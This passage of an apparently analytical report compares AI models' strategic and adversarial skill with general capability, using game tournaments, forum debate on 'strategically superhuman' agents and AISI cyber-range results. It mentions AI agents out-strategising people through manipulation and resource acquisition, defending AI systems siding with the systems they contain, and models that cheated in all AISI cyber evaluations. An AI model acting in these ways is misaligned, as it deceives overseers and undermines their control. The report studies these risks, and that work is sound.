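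They would also have to use the same opponents throughout. Human opponents improve, partly by using AI themselves, so a model's win rate could stay flat while its ability rose. Programs that are never updated avoid this problem, but developers might train models to beat those particular programs.

Two or three models would not be enough to distinguish a fixed offset from slower growth. After one year, a fixed offset predicts an ability of 155 and slower growth predicts 149, but a developer's priorities can shift a model by a few points in a single subject. After two years the difference is 12 points, which would be easier to detect. Researchers could test the flat hypothesis by comparing models with the same general capability from developers who did and did not train for the contest, but developers would need to disclose more about training than most do.

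A constant lag still permits prediction. If the lag is eight months and task horizons double every four months, it equals two doublings, so a forecaster who would otherwise expect an even match at a 16-hour horizon should expect it at 64 hours. A lengthening lag also permits prediction if its growth is known. Only the flat hypothesis makes the date depend on a decision by developers, which horizon trends don't capture.

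### The ability to outcompete people

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people concerned about existential risk should focus on "strategically superhuman" agents. By this its author means AI agents that outperform even the most capable human groups when acting strategically in the real world. The post lists three kinds of skill that such action requires at present:

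- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting the plans as situations change.

One forecast is that AI agents will pose no existential risk until they reach human level at strategic action, and will pose such risk soon afterwards. Many other abilities matter less on this view, because an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade a person to do it.

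The post treats strategic ability as partly separate from general progress. A system better than the best human at everything would be strategically superhuman by definition, but AI could reach that level in strategy before or after it does so in other fields. The post also considers AI systems that rapidly improve AI research. These systems would learn almost everything about people from records, without interacting with anyone during training, and might not reach superhuman strategy at a realistic cost. The post calls this outcome implausible but possible, and it would leave strategic ability behind other abilities for a long time.

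In the discussion, one commenter objected that the threshold would move if people used AI to become better strategists, so AI agents might never outperform them. The author accepted this in principle but expected AI systems to be able to copy many of people's improvements. Another commenter thought that agents with better strategic reasoning would at first have only a limited advantage, since people would have many other AI tools.

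The author replied that the definition concerns effective action, including the resources to carry it out. An agent confined to a laptop is therefore not strategically superhuman, however well it reasons. The definition is useful for describing danger but hard to forecast with, because an agent could cross the threshold by getting money or access without becoming more capable, and a trend in benchmark scores would not show this.

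### Whether long-term strategy rewards intelligence

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that AI will have a large advantage in short-term work and a much smaller one in long-term strategy. By short-term work they mean work whose products people can judge on their own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. By contrast, nobody can confidently assess a company's ten-year strategy until the company has carried it out.

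Barak and Edelman argue that a better mind would gain little from planning many moves ahead in a complex system, mainly because the system's future becomes unpredictable at some point. Weather models that need enormous computing power beat simple rules for days or weeks ahead, but their advantage shrinks further out. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where many people who are themselves hard to predict affect the outcome.

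Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

In their view, the relevant contest is between an AI that makes long-term plans and people with short-term AI tools. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. Suppose the tools add 10 points a year to the human side's strength. An AI that gains 15 points a year would then need three years, instead of one, to close a 15-point gap.

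The evidence from chess is mixed. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the release of AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. They think business differs from chess because it is much less predictable.

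The first commenter to reply at length agreed that short, well-defined tasks would probably favour AI but rejected the inference from the Swedish data. Executives are still unusually intelligent, experience matters a great deal, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. Different mental abilities are also only modestly correlated, so the people who are best at one are seldom the best at another. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, someone three standard deviations above average on one ability would on average be 1.5 above on the other. The commenter thought executives' high pay, if anything, suggests their ability strongly affects their firms.

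The reply also argued that AI with superhuman short-term skills could be dangerous without superior long-term plans, because people would come to rely on AI systems to contain other AI systems, and the defending systems might side with the systems they were meant to contain. Another commenter questioned the weather analogy, arguing that an agent can accumulate money and technology over long periods without predicting events in detail, and that the more it has, the better it can cope with surprises.

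The objections to the Swedish data are convincing, since a group selected for many qualities is weak evidence about the effect of one. The point about unpredictability is stronger, but it concerns how much a given advantage raises the chance of winning, not whether models have that advantage. With the slope of 0.1 used earlier for benchmarks, a 10-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning. In a contest with a slope of 0.01, where luck matters much more, the same lead gives 52%. Long strategic contests may have shallow slopes, and a model's adversarial ability could then follow the general factor closely while its win rate barely changed.

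### Reasons to expect a lag and reasons to doubt it

Feedback is sparse in many contests. A negotiator or a chess player may make dozens of decisions and learn only at the end whether they worked. Barak and Edelman argue that the learning signal can shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 36% of attempts get through 20 steps but 0.6% get through 100. AlphaZero could return to any position and try another move, which a company negotiating with a real customer cannot do. Long tasks without an opponent also have sparse feedback, but a program can often check parts of the work along the way.

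Training opponents are also scarce. Expert negotiators and network defenders are expensive and cannot play millions of rounds. Weak opponents don't punish mistakes, so a model trained against them may learn habits that a strong opponent would exploit. *On the Limitations of Elo* notes that learning algorithms are much harder to design for games with strong cycles, such as StarCraft II.

Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, is the main reason to doubt a lasting lag in adversarial performance. It supplies unlimited opponents that improve as the system does. But in a game with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors, a system that learns only to beat its latest version may repeat the same strategies without getting stronger. Some developers address this by training against all previous versions. Self-play also needs rules that a computer can simulate, and a copy of a model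 may be a poor substitute for a human customer or an experienced intruder.

Much of the reasoning used in negotiation and other contests, such as planning ahead, keeping track of evidence and noticing one's own errors, also helps with mathematics and software. If these shared skills matter most, adversarial ability should rise with the general factor even without special training. The factor will explain less of adversarial ability if predicting and deceiving an opponent matter more.

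Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, raises the possibility that AI will lag in strategy when it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which it matches people across most mental work. Seth Herd replied that a system not limited by biology or skull size would soon outpace people in all domains. That is compatible with a short lag but not a growing one.

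*Don't treat AI's skillset as static* warns against assuming that AI will improve only at what it already does well. AI could not write working code until 2021 and could not do so autonomously until 2025. In 2021 it also could not do arithmetic reliably. This history makes a permanent weakness against opponents unlikely, but it doesn't settle which hypothesis is right, because developers worked hard on code and mathematics and neither skill might have improved without that effort.

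## Evidence from games against other players

Games are convenient for measuring adversarial performance because they have fixed rules, a clear result and an opponent who is trying to win. In recent tournaments between language models, models with high general scores usually beat models with much lower ones. General scores are less useful for predicting which of the leading models will win. Few of the tournaments include skilled human players.

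### Fifty newly generated betting games

The most detailed evidence comes from *GenStrat* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which ran a tournament of twelve language models on newly invented card games. Training data contains a great deal about poker and chess, so a good result at either may partly reflect memory. The researchers therefore wrote a program that generates two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. The program rejects badly designed games, such as those in which one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals when both players move at random. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible.

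One of these games uses eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, puts three into the pot and gets three cards. There are up to two rounds of betting, and between them a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. The higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three. A model has to read these rules, plan several steps ahead and guess what the opponent holds.

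Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, to reduce the effect of luck. Nine models played one another in April and May 2026. Three newer models joined in September and met only three to five opponents each, so their ratings are less certain. The final data contain 40,412 matches.

The researchers measured each result by its chip margin, which is one model's gain minus the other's. Winning three chips gives a margin of six, because the opponent loses three. They then rated the models so that the difference between any two ratings is the expected margin. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated 0.72 and Meta's much older Llama 3.3 70B is rated −2.56, so the expected margin is 3.28 chips per game. Their actual average margin was 3.20. The last column of the table gives each model's score on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

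| Model | Rating (chips per game) | 95% interval | LMArena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 | 1474 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 1475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 | 1497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 | 1487 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 1472 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 | 1502 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | – |
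| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | 1452 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | 1417 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | 1433 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | 1441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | 1318 |

The broad pattern agrees with the third premise, since newer and larger models lead and older open-weight models trail. The order of the top four is uncertain because their intervals overlap. The ranking also depends somewhat on the scoring. Ranking the models by how often they win, instead of by chips, gives a correlation of only 0.77 with this table, because some models win often but by small amounts.

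### How much one rating explains

A model's strength varies from game to game. Shadarevian and colleagues separated the variance in models' overall ratings from the variance specific to each model in each game. After they removed noise, the first was 0.76 and the second was 0.26, so a model's overall rating accounts for roughly 75% of the variance between models in any one game.

Much of that 75% comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which is far behind the other eleven models. Without it, the game-specific variance rises to 0.65 times the overall variance, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.31, and the share that the overall rating explains falls to about 60%. A single rating therefore separates strong models from weak ones well, but the particular game matters more between models of similar strength.

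Shadarevian and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, after subtracting each model's average over the 50 games. The subtraction removes overall strength, so the analysis describes only how a model's results vary around its own average. The first factor accounts for 38% of this variance, which therefore can't be compared with the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found for benchmarks. In games that score high on this factor, strong models gain more than usual and weak models lose more. In 95% of simulations of noise with no common pattern, the first factor's share was below 33%, so the pattern is probably real but modest.

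The models' results differ most in games where the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. Shadarevian and colleagues call this property temporal contingency, and it correlates at 0.73 with the factor. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.6 chips on the eight hardest games, compared with 3.3 on all 50. Hard games also tend to have larger stakes, and adjusting for this reduces the ratio between the two gaps from 1.7 to 1.35.

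The results contain little sign of cycles, which a single rating cannot represent. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that played each other, the higher-rated model came out ahead on average, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, beat the higher-rated GPT-5.4 by an average of 0.44 chips, but over only 80 paired deals.

### Strategic skill and general capability

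To check whether the ratings reflect anything broader than skill at this kind of card game, Shadarevian and colleagues predicted how strong each model would be on ten more generated games before anyone had played them. The predicted order had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual order. On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation between the original ranking and the new results was 0.83.

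They then built six other kinds of games: three card games, a board game in which players cannot see the whole board, a market with competing products, and a negotiation over a contract. Results in the individual games correlated with the original ranking at 0.66 to 0.88, and results averaged over all six correlated with it at 0.95. Skill in the betting games evidently carries over to other games, including the market and the negotiation, where the players' interests partly overlap.

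General capability alone could explain this, since a more capable model might simply do better at everything. Shadarevian and colleagues tested that possibility with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two rankings agree after removing what a third ranking explains. Across the ten models that played the new games, LMArena scores have a rank correlation of 0.72 with the original game ranking and also 0.72 with the six new games. The partial correlation between the two sets of games is

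(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72)/(1 − 0.72²) = 0.43/0.48, or about 0.90.

If general capability were the only link between the two sets of games, and LMArena measured it perfectly, the partial correlation would be about zero. It is 0.90, which means that models that do better at the original games than their LMArena scores suggest, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, also do better than those scores suggest at the new ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 do worse than their scores suggest on both sets. One would expect this pattern if models have a strategic skill that is partly separate from general capability.

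A single general capability behind all three rankings could also explain these numbers, without any strategic skill. Suppose it has a correlation of 0.975 with each set of games but only 0.74 with LMArena. The expected correlation is then 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.95 between the two sets of games, and 0.975 × 0.74 = 0.72 between either set and LMArena, which matches all three observed correlations. The partial correlation may therefore mean only that LMArena is a poor measure of general capability. That is plausible, because LMArena scores depend on which answers users like, and users may not notice errors in reasoning.

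The sample is also small, with ten models. The 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from 0.34 to 1.00, and a change in the ranking of a few models could alter the correlation considerably. The researchers had planned the test on three of the six new games, where the correlation was 0.98, and calculated the six-game correlation afterwards. Repeating the test with more models and a broad index such as the ECI in place of LMArena would give much stronger evidence for or against a separate strategic skill.

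### The same models on capability indices

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have nearly equal ECI scores, 166 and 164. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, gives both a score of 51 on its own general index at the high-effort setting that Shadarevian and colleagues used. In the tournament, however, Astra's rating was 0.27 chips higher. When the two models met, Astra won by an average of 0.84 chips over 100 paired deals.

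Claude Fable 5.1 also did no better than Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both are rated 0.45. The news site ProPakistani reports that in June 2026, Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5 first out of 198 models with an ECI of 161. Sonnet 4.6 was already available then, so if it was on the list, its ECI was below 161. Fable 5.1 has since reached 164.

The tie may be partly due to the settings, because Sonnet 4.6 ran at maximum effort and Fable 5.1 only at high effort. Fable 5.1 also did better on harder games. On the eight games with the most temporal contingency, it had a rating of 1.22 and Sonnet 4.6 had 0.54, although the intervals overlap. Easy games may hide differences between capable models, as saturated benchmarks do.

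The rating gaps also aren't proportional to the gaps in ECI. Epoch AI gives the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI of 144.6, about 19 points below Fable 5.1. When the index launched, a gain of about 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's task horizon, so 19 points would be close to four doublings. But the two models were only 0.29 chips apart in the tournament, almost the same as the 0.27 chips between Astra and Fable 5.1, whose ECI scores differ by 2 points.

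On the eight hardest games, Fable 5.1's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro grows to about one chip, so the mismatch shrinks when the games are hard enough. Three models are too few to establish a conversion rate, but these results show how far off a forecast based on the ECI could be when the models are close together.

### Perfect play without reading the opponent

The ratings compare the models only with one another, so they cannot show absolute skill. For 27 of the 50 games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate a Nash equilibrium and use it as an opponent. The five leading models in this test broke even against it, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. No model beat it, as the theory predicts.

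The researchers also compared individual decisions with the best available move. On the hardest third of the games they could check, the leading models chose a best move 93% of the time and the weakest models 69% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so in 99.1% of its decisions overall. Because the games were new, these results are evidence against the hypothesis that adversarial ability does not improve until developers train for the particular contest. The evidence is weaker if developers trained the models on many similar card games.

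A model can break even against an equilibrium player and still be easy to exploit, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock breaks even against random play. Shadarevian and colleagues found a mild version of this problem. Equilibrium play sometimes requires a player to choose at random between two moves, for example to bluff with a weak hand only some of the time. GPT-6 Astra's answer varied in only 9% of such situations when the researchers gave it the same prompt ten times.

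An ideal opponent could use this predictability to win an estimated 0.06 chips per deal from the leading models and 0.13 from the weakest. These amounts are small, but the estimate assumes that the model plays perfectly everywhere else, and it covers only solved games. Most of the other 23 games are too large to solve, and they include most of the hardest ones.

Knowing the opponent's strategy helped more. In a separate experiment, several models played against fixed programs that other models had written. Some received a description of the program's strategy, which raised their average margin by 0.72 chips per game. In five games where the researchers could calculate the best possible response, the leading models came close to that response when they had the description. Without the description, GPT-5.4 got 81% of the way from the worst response to the best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 71%.

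The models' reasoning about opponents didn't produce a similar gain. An AI judge scored the reasoning behind 9,778 moves for how much it considered the opponent, the model's hidden cards and later steps in the game. Reasoning about hidden cards and later steps was associated with higher margins in the games that demanded it, but reasoning about the opponent was not. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was also smaller in games where the best move depended more on who the opponent was. General capability may therefore help models less with reading an opponent than with planning.

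In one three-card game, the rules publicly reveal who holds the queen, so anyone betting against that player must hold the king or the jack. The equilibrium strategy is to bet with the king and to bluff with the jack nine times out of 13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed. But Llama 3.3 70B called every bet when it held the queen, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra's rating for that game was −0.95, although it ranked first overall. A person who played Llama repeatedly would soon stop bluffing.

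Astra had no chance to learn this, because each match was a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know whom they were playing. Adapting to an opponent also helps very little in these games. When the researchers simulated simple players, the best move against a specific opponent did almost no better than the best move against the average one. The tournament is therefore good evidence that general capability helps with planning under uncertainty, but weak evidence about how models would do against an adaptive opponent.

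### Kaggle's Game Arena

Kaggle, Google's site for machine learning competitions, runs the public platform Game Arena with Google DeepMind. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes games such as Go and poker as excellent tests of planning and reasoning over long horizons. If so, Game Arena rankings should at least roughly resemble rankings of models by task horizon.

The platform began with chess in 2025. According to Chessdom, a chess news site, the models received the position as text, with no tools and no check on whether a move was legal. Each pair of models played at least 40 matches to produce an Elo-like ranking. OpenAI's o3 won a separate exhibition tournament.

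*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes two more games, Werewolf and poker, added in February 2026. In Werewolf, players talk and vote to find the "werewolves" among them, who lie to avoid detection. Each model has to play both sides, so the game tests the ability both to deceive and to detect deception. The poker game is heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which two players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and the Werewolf rankings at the time. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes that the two models detected contradictions between what other Werewolf players claimed and how they voted.

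By the end of March the rankings had changed. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro entered the ranking for Four in a Row, another game on the platform, in first place with 676 Elo points. GPT-5.4 was second with 585, and Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader, was 199 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the usual Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would win about 63% of its games against GPT-5.4 and 76% against Gemini 3 Pro. In poker, Claude Opus 4.6 entered in second place, winning an average of 31.9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand).

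These rankings partly follow general capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, compared with 150 for GPT-5, so its lead in chess and Werewolf is unsurprising. General capability is a weaker explanation for Gemini 3 Flash's second place in both, because Google's Flash models are smaller and cheaper than its Pro models. Flash models also rank high in other contests, including third in the tournament that Shadarevian and colleagues ran. Google may train its models in ways that help with games, much as Anthropic's focus on software shows up in its models' benchmark scores.

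These results do not measure how the models compare with skilled people. The chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and three well-known poker players commented on the February matches, but the rankings come only from models playing one another.

Libratus, which Shadarevian and colleagues cite, beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit poker, but it was a specialized program, like AlphaGo, so its success is little evidence about general models. A pool of only language models can also hide weaknesses that they share. If none of them punishes a certain mistake, a model can keep making it and still rise in the rankings, then lose to an opponent who exploits it, as happened to strong Go programs.

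### Chess ratings and illegal moves

Evaluators can rate a model's chess on a scale close to the human one by having it play engines set to known strengths. The best language models play far worse than strong human players. *ChessBench* (2026), a July 2026 summary that credits the chatbot Claude as its author, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 1149 Elo, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1119, Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1100 and GPT-5.4 at 1029. Grandmasters are usually rated at least 2500. The two scales may not match exactly, but if they did, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about one point in 2,400 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

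The ranking follows general capability only loosely. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest ECI in June, is not among the top five by rating, while a Flash model is third. The ratings are also much lower than task horizons would suggest. A model that can complete software tasks lasting several hours would struggle against an ordinary club player in a game that takes about as long.

Some of this weakness comes from losing track of the position rather than from poor strategy. A language model has to follow the game from text, and if it loses track, it may try an illegal move and forfeit. *ChessBench* defines coherence as the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coherence was 0.81, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. To get through 81% of 40-move games without an illegal move, a model must make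 legal moves about 99.5% of the time. Human players who know the rules rarely make illegal moves.

Forfeits lower a model's estimated rating more when its opponent is weaker. Suppose a model plays at a 1200 level in the games it completes but forfeits 19% of its games. Against an opponent rated 1200, it would score 40.5% instead of 50%, and its estimated rating would be 1133, or 67 points below its level in completed games. Against an opponent rated 800, it would score about 74% instead of 91%, and its estimated rating would be 978, or 222 points below that level.

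That error is sizeable, but much smaller than the gap of about 1,350 points between the best model and a grandmaster. The summary nevertheless attributes the weak ratings to lost board state. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, but was rated 120 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is evidence against such a simple explanation. Losing track of the position could also cause legal but bad moves, which the coherence score would miss, so the total effect may be larger than forfeits alone suggest.

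In the summary's main experiment, Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves in each position. Its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%, which suggests that working out the legal moves was a large part of the problem. But at that rate, it would have only about a 4% chance of making ten legal moves in a row. Failure to pick a move from a given list is more likely due to not following instructions than to poor chess.

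Errors like these are much less likely to distort the betting-game ratings. Shadarevian and colleagues gave models a menu of legal actions at every turn, and replaced an answer with a random legal action only if their software could not interpret it. The worst-affected model had 0.33% of its moves replaced. This difference in design probably explains part of why leading models look close to perfect in small card games and like beginners in chess, though chess is also a far larger game.

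### Text games with human players

Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built TextArena, a public platform where language models play text games against one another and against people. At publication it offered 74 games, of which 16 were for one player, 47 for two and 11 for larger groups. The researchers had tested 283 models, including many submitted by outside developers.

The ranking uses TrueSkill, a rating system for games that works with teams and any number of players. Every new player starts with a rating of 25 and high uncertainty, which shrinks as results accumulate. Each game also has labels for up to five skills, such as bluffing, persuasion, spatial thinking and adaptability. A model's score for a skill is a weighted average of its ratings in the games with that label. Two models with similar overall ratings can have different skill profiles, but these profiles depend on the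 researchers' choice of labels. Nobody has shown that the labels correspond to separate abilities.

TextArena is unusual in including human opponents, but it combines all of them into a single player called "Humanity", which makes the comparison hard to interpret. If half of a model's human opponents are experts who beat it 90% of the time and half are beginners who beat it 10% of the time, the model wins half its games and gets the same rating as Humanity, although it isn't evenly matched with any of them. The rating would also change if more experts visited the site, even if the model stayed the same.

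Guertler and colleagues warn that TextArena's preliminary rankings mix skill at the games with the ability to understand the rules and follow the required format. Some reasoning models sometimes revealed their own cards or secret roles during play. A model that does this in a bluffing game will lose to almost any opponent, but the loss is little evidence of whether it could have planned a good bluff. The researchers don't compare the rankings with general benchmarks, so TextArena provides no direct estimate of how strongly success in these games depends on the general factor.

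Hu, Huo and colleagues made that comparison in *Lmgame Bench*, but for single-player games such as Tetris, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and Super Mario Bros. They compared eight models' rankings on 20 benchmarks and found that the game rankings correlated highly with those on mathematics and coding tests. They also modelled each game's ranking as a weighted sum of rankings on other benchmarks. Mathematics and coding had the most weight for Tetris and Sokoban, and language skills had the most for a courtroom detective game. With eight models, a weighted sum of eight or more benchmarks can reproduce almost any ranking, so these weights are only suggestive.

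Hu and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence that games and other tasks share skills. They trained a small language model on Sokoban and Tetris, and it improved at some planning and spatial reasoning tasks outside those games. When they trained it on school-level mathematics problems instead, it got better at Tetris. This fits the idea that general progress brings some skill at games without special training. However, neither game has an opponent, so the results don't show whether skill at reading or deceiving another player would improve similarly.

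### Programs that compete

*CodeClash* (2025) adds an opponent to software engineering, the kind of work on which METR bases most of its task horizons. Each model writes and maintains a program that competes against other models' programs, for example to eliminate opponents, collect resources or make a profit. In each of a tournament's many rounds, every model has a limited number of turns to edit its program, and then the programs run against one another without further help from the models.

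A model can adapt between rounds, which was not possible in the single deals of Shadarevian and colleagues' tournament. But it remembers earlier rounds only through what it has written into its own files, and in the standard setup it cannot see its opponents' code. It has to work out why it lost, change its strategy and leave useful notes for the next round. Its rivals are also revising their programs, so a change that wins one round may not work in the next.

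Because the task is mostly programming, the ranking probably follows coding benchmarks more closely than a chess ranking would.

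## Evidence from cyber attacks, persuasion and bargaining

The forecasts concern contests without the clear rules of games, such as breaking into a company's network, changing people's minds or haggling over a price. More capable models have done better at all three, and AI systems have already beaten human experts in written conversation. The tests differ in how much resistance the models met. The cyber tests had no defender, the people in the persuasion studies weren't trying to win anything, and the models that bargained faced only other models.

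### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's indices for mathematics and software engineering take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index. The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so to build its cybersecurity index, the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI added 34 of them to the general set and estimated every capability, difficulty and slope again in one joint fit. It then re-estimated each model's capability from that model's cyber scores alone, as it does for the other subjects.

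Suppose models with general capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 score 27%, 50% and 73% on a cyber benchmark, which gives the benchmark a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A fourth model also has a general capability of 160 but scores 88%. That score has log-odds of 2, so the model's Cyber ECI is 170, 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Its residual, the part of its cyber skill that general capability doesn't account for, is 10 points.

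A residual like this can identify an unusual model, but because of how Epoch AI scales its domain indices, it cannot show whether cyber skill as a whole is outpacing general capability. The joint fit also starts by giving each model a single number for cyber skill and everything else, which assumes the premise in question. The second step only partly relaxes that assumption, because it reuses the difficulties and slopes from the first.

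Some of the most interesting models lack the scores needed to calculate a residual. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR put at 16 hours or more, has a Cyber ECI but too few other scores for a general one. In a separate analysis reported by Bogaart and colleagues, Timothée Chauvin and researchers at Epoch AI found it unclear whether Mythos was ahead of the trend in discovering vulnerabilities, but they judged it a big jump in exploiting them. If one of these skills can jump without the other, a single cyber score hides a difference that matters to both attackers and defenders.

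### Cyber task horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, measures cyber skill in the same units as METR. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. It reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, whereas METR's headline figure uses 50%.

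In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software tasks over about the same period, again at 80% success.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
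| AISI's cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The February figure is close to METR's, and leaving out any single model keeps AISI's estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Cyber and software horizons therefore grew at about the same rate until early 2026. That supports a common factor, though a narrow one would be enough to explain the match, because both suites consist mostly of work with code. A forecaster who relied on the November figure would have expected about half the yearly growth that AISI estimated three months later.

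Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The six longest tasks in the suite take human experts at least eight hours each. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires almost five doublings, which would take nearly two years at 4.7 months each. Mythos Preview came about half a year after Sonnet 4.5.

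Six tasks are too few to measure the jump precisely, and AISI has little data on how long they take people. AISI says it cannot tell whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. The result also depends on a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), which AISI set low to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI later found that raising such caps changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve, so the doubling time partly depends on the cap evaluators choose. In July 2026 it also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes their successes harder to interpret.

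If Marcus is right that Mythos Preview's general score was close to trend, its cyber skill ran ahead of the general factor. That would partly support the third premise, since cyber skill would not be lagging, but it would also count against it, since a forecaster who watched only the general index would have underestimated the model's cyber skill.

### Simulated attacks on undefended networks

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack instead of a single step. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.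 Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in the horizon tests.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI reports that the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

According to AISI, neither network had defenders or defensive software. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore drew no conclusion about whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

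AISI said in April 2026 that it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. In July, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted that "The Last Ones" still didn't account for active defence. By 26 October 2026, AISI's blog had listed no results from a defended range. The closest result comes from a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used models to look for configuration errors in their own defended cloud platform, but the models were helping the defenders and had no opponent.

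An undefended range tests whether a model can carry out a long series of dependent steps and recover from its own mistakes, so it is closer to METR's long tasks than to a contest with an opponent. A model is unlikely to do better on a defended network than on an undefended one, but the ranking of models may differ between the two.

Suppose one model completes an undefended range in 60% of attempts, and each of its 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a defender, who then ends the attack. It gets through all the steps unnoticed 19% of the time (0.95³²), so it succeeds against the defender in about 12% of attempts. A second model completes the undefended range in only 30% of attempts but has a 1% chance of alerting the defender at each step. It goes unnoticed 72% of the time and succeeds in about 22% of attempts, so it does better against the defender despite doing worse on the undefended range.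 AISI's ranges cannot reveal this kind of reversal because they don't reward caution.

In a study by RAND, an American research organisation, people with and without technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. In a later RAND paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The comparison doesn't isolate the gain in capability, because the models were newer and also worked as agents instead of answering questions in a chat.

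Sperisen and colleagues think such challenges may be close to saturation, and that useful tests will probably need defenders who can detect and counter attacks. Those tests would cost much more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that AI may help defenders, which tests without defenders don't measure. If it does, an attacker's skill could double while its success rate against real networks stayed the same.

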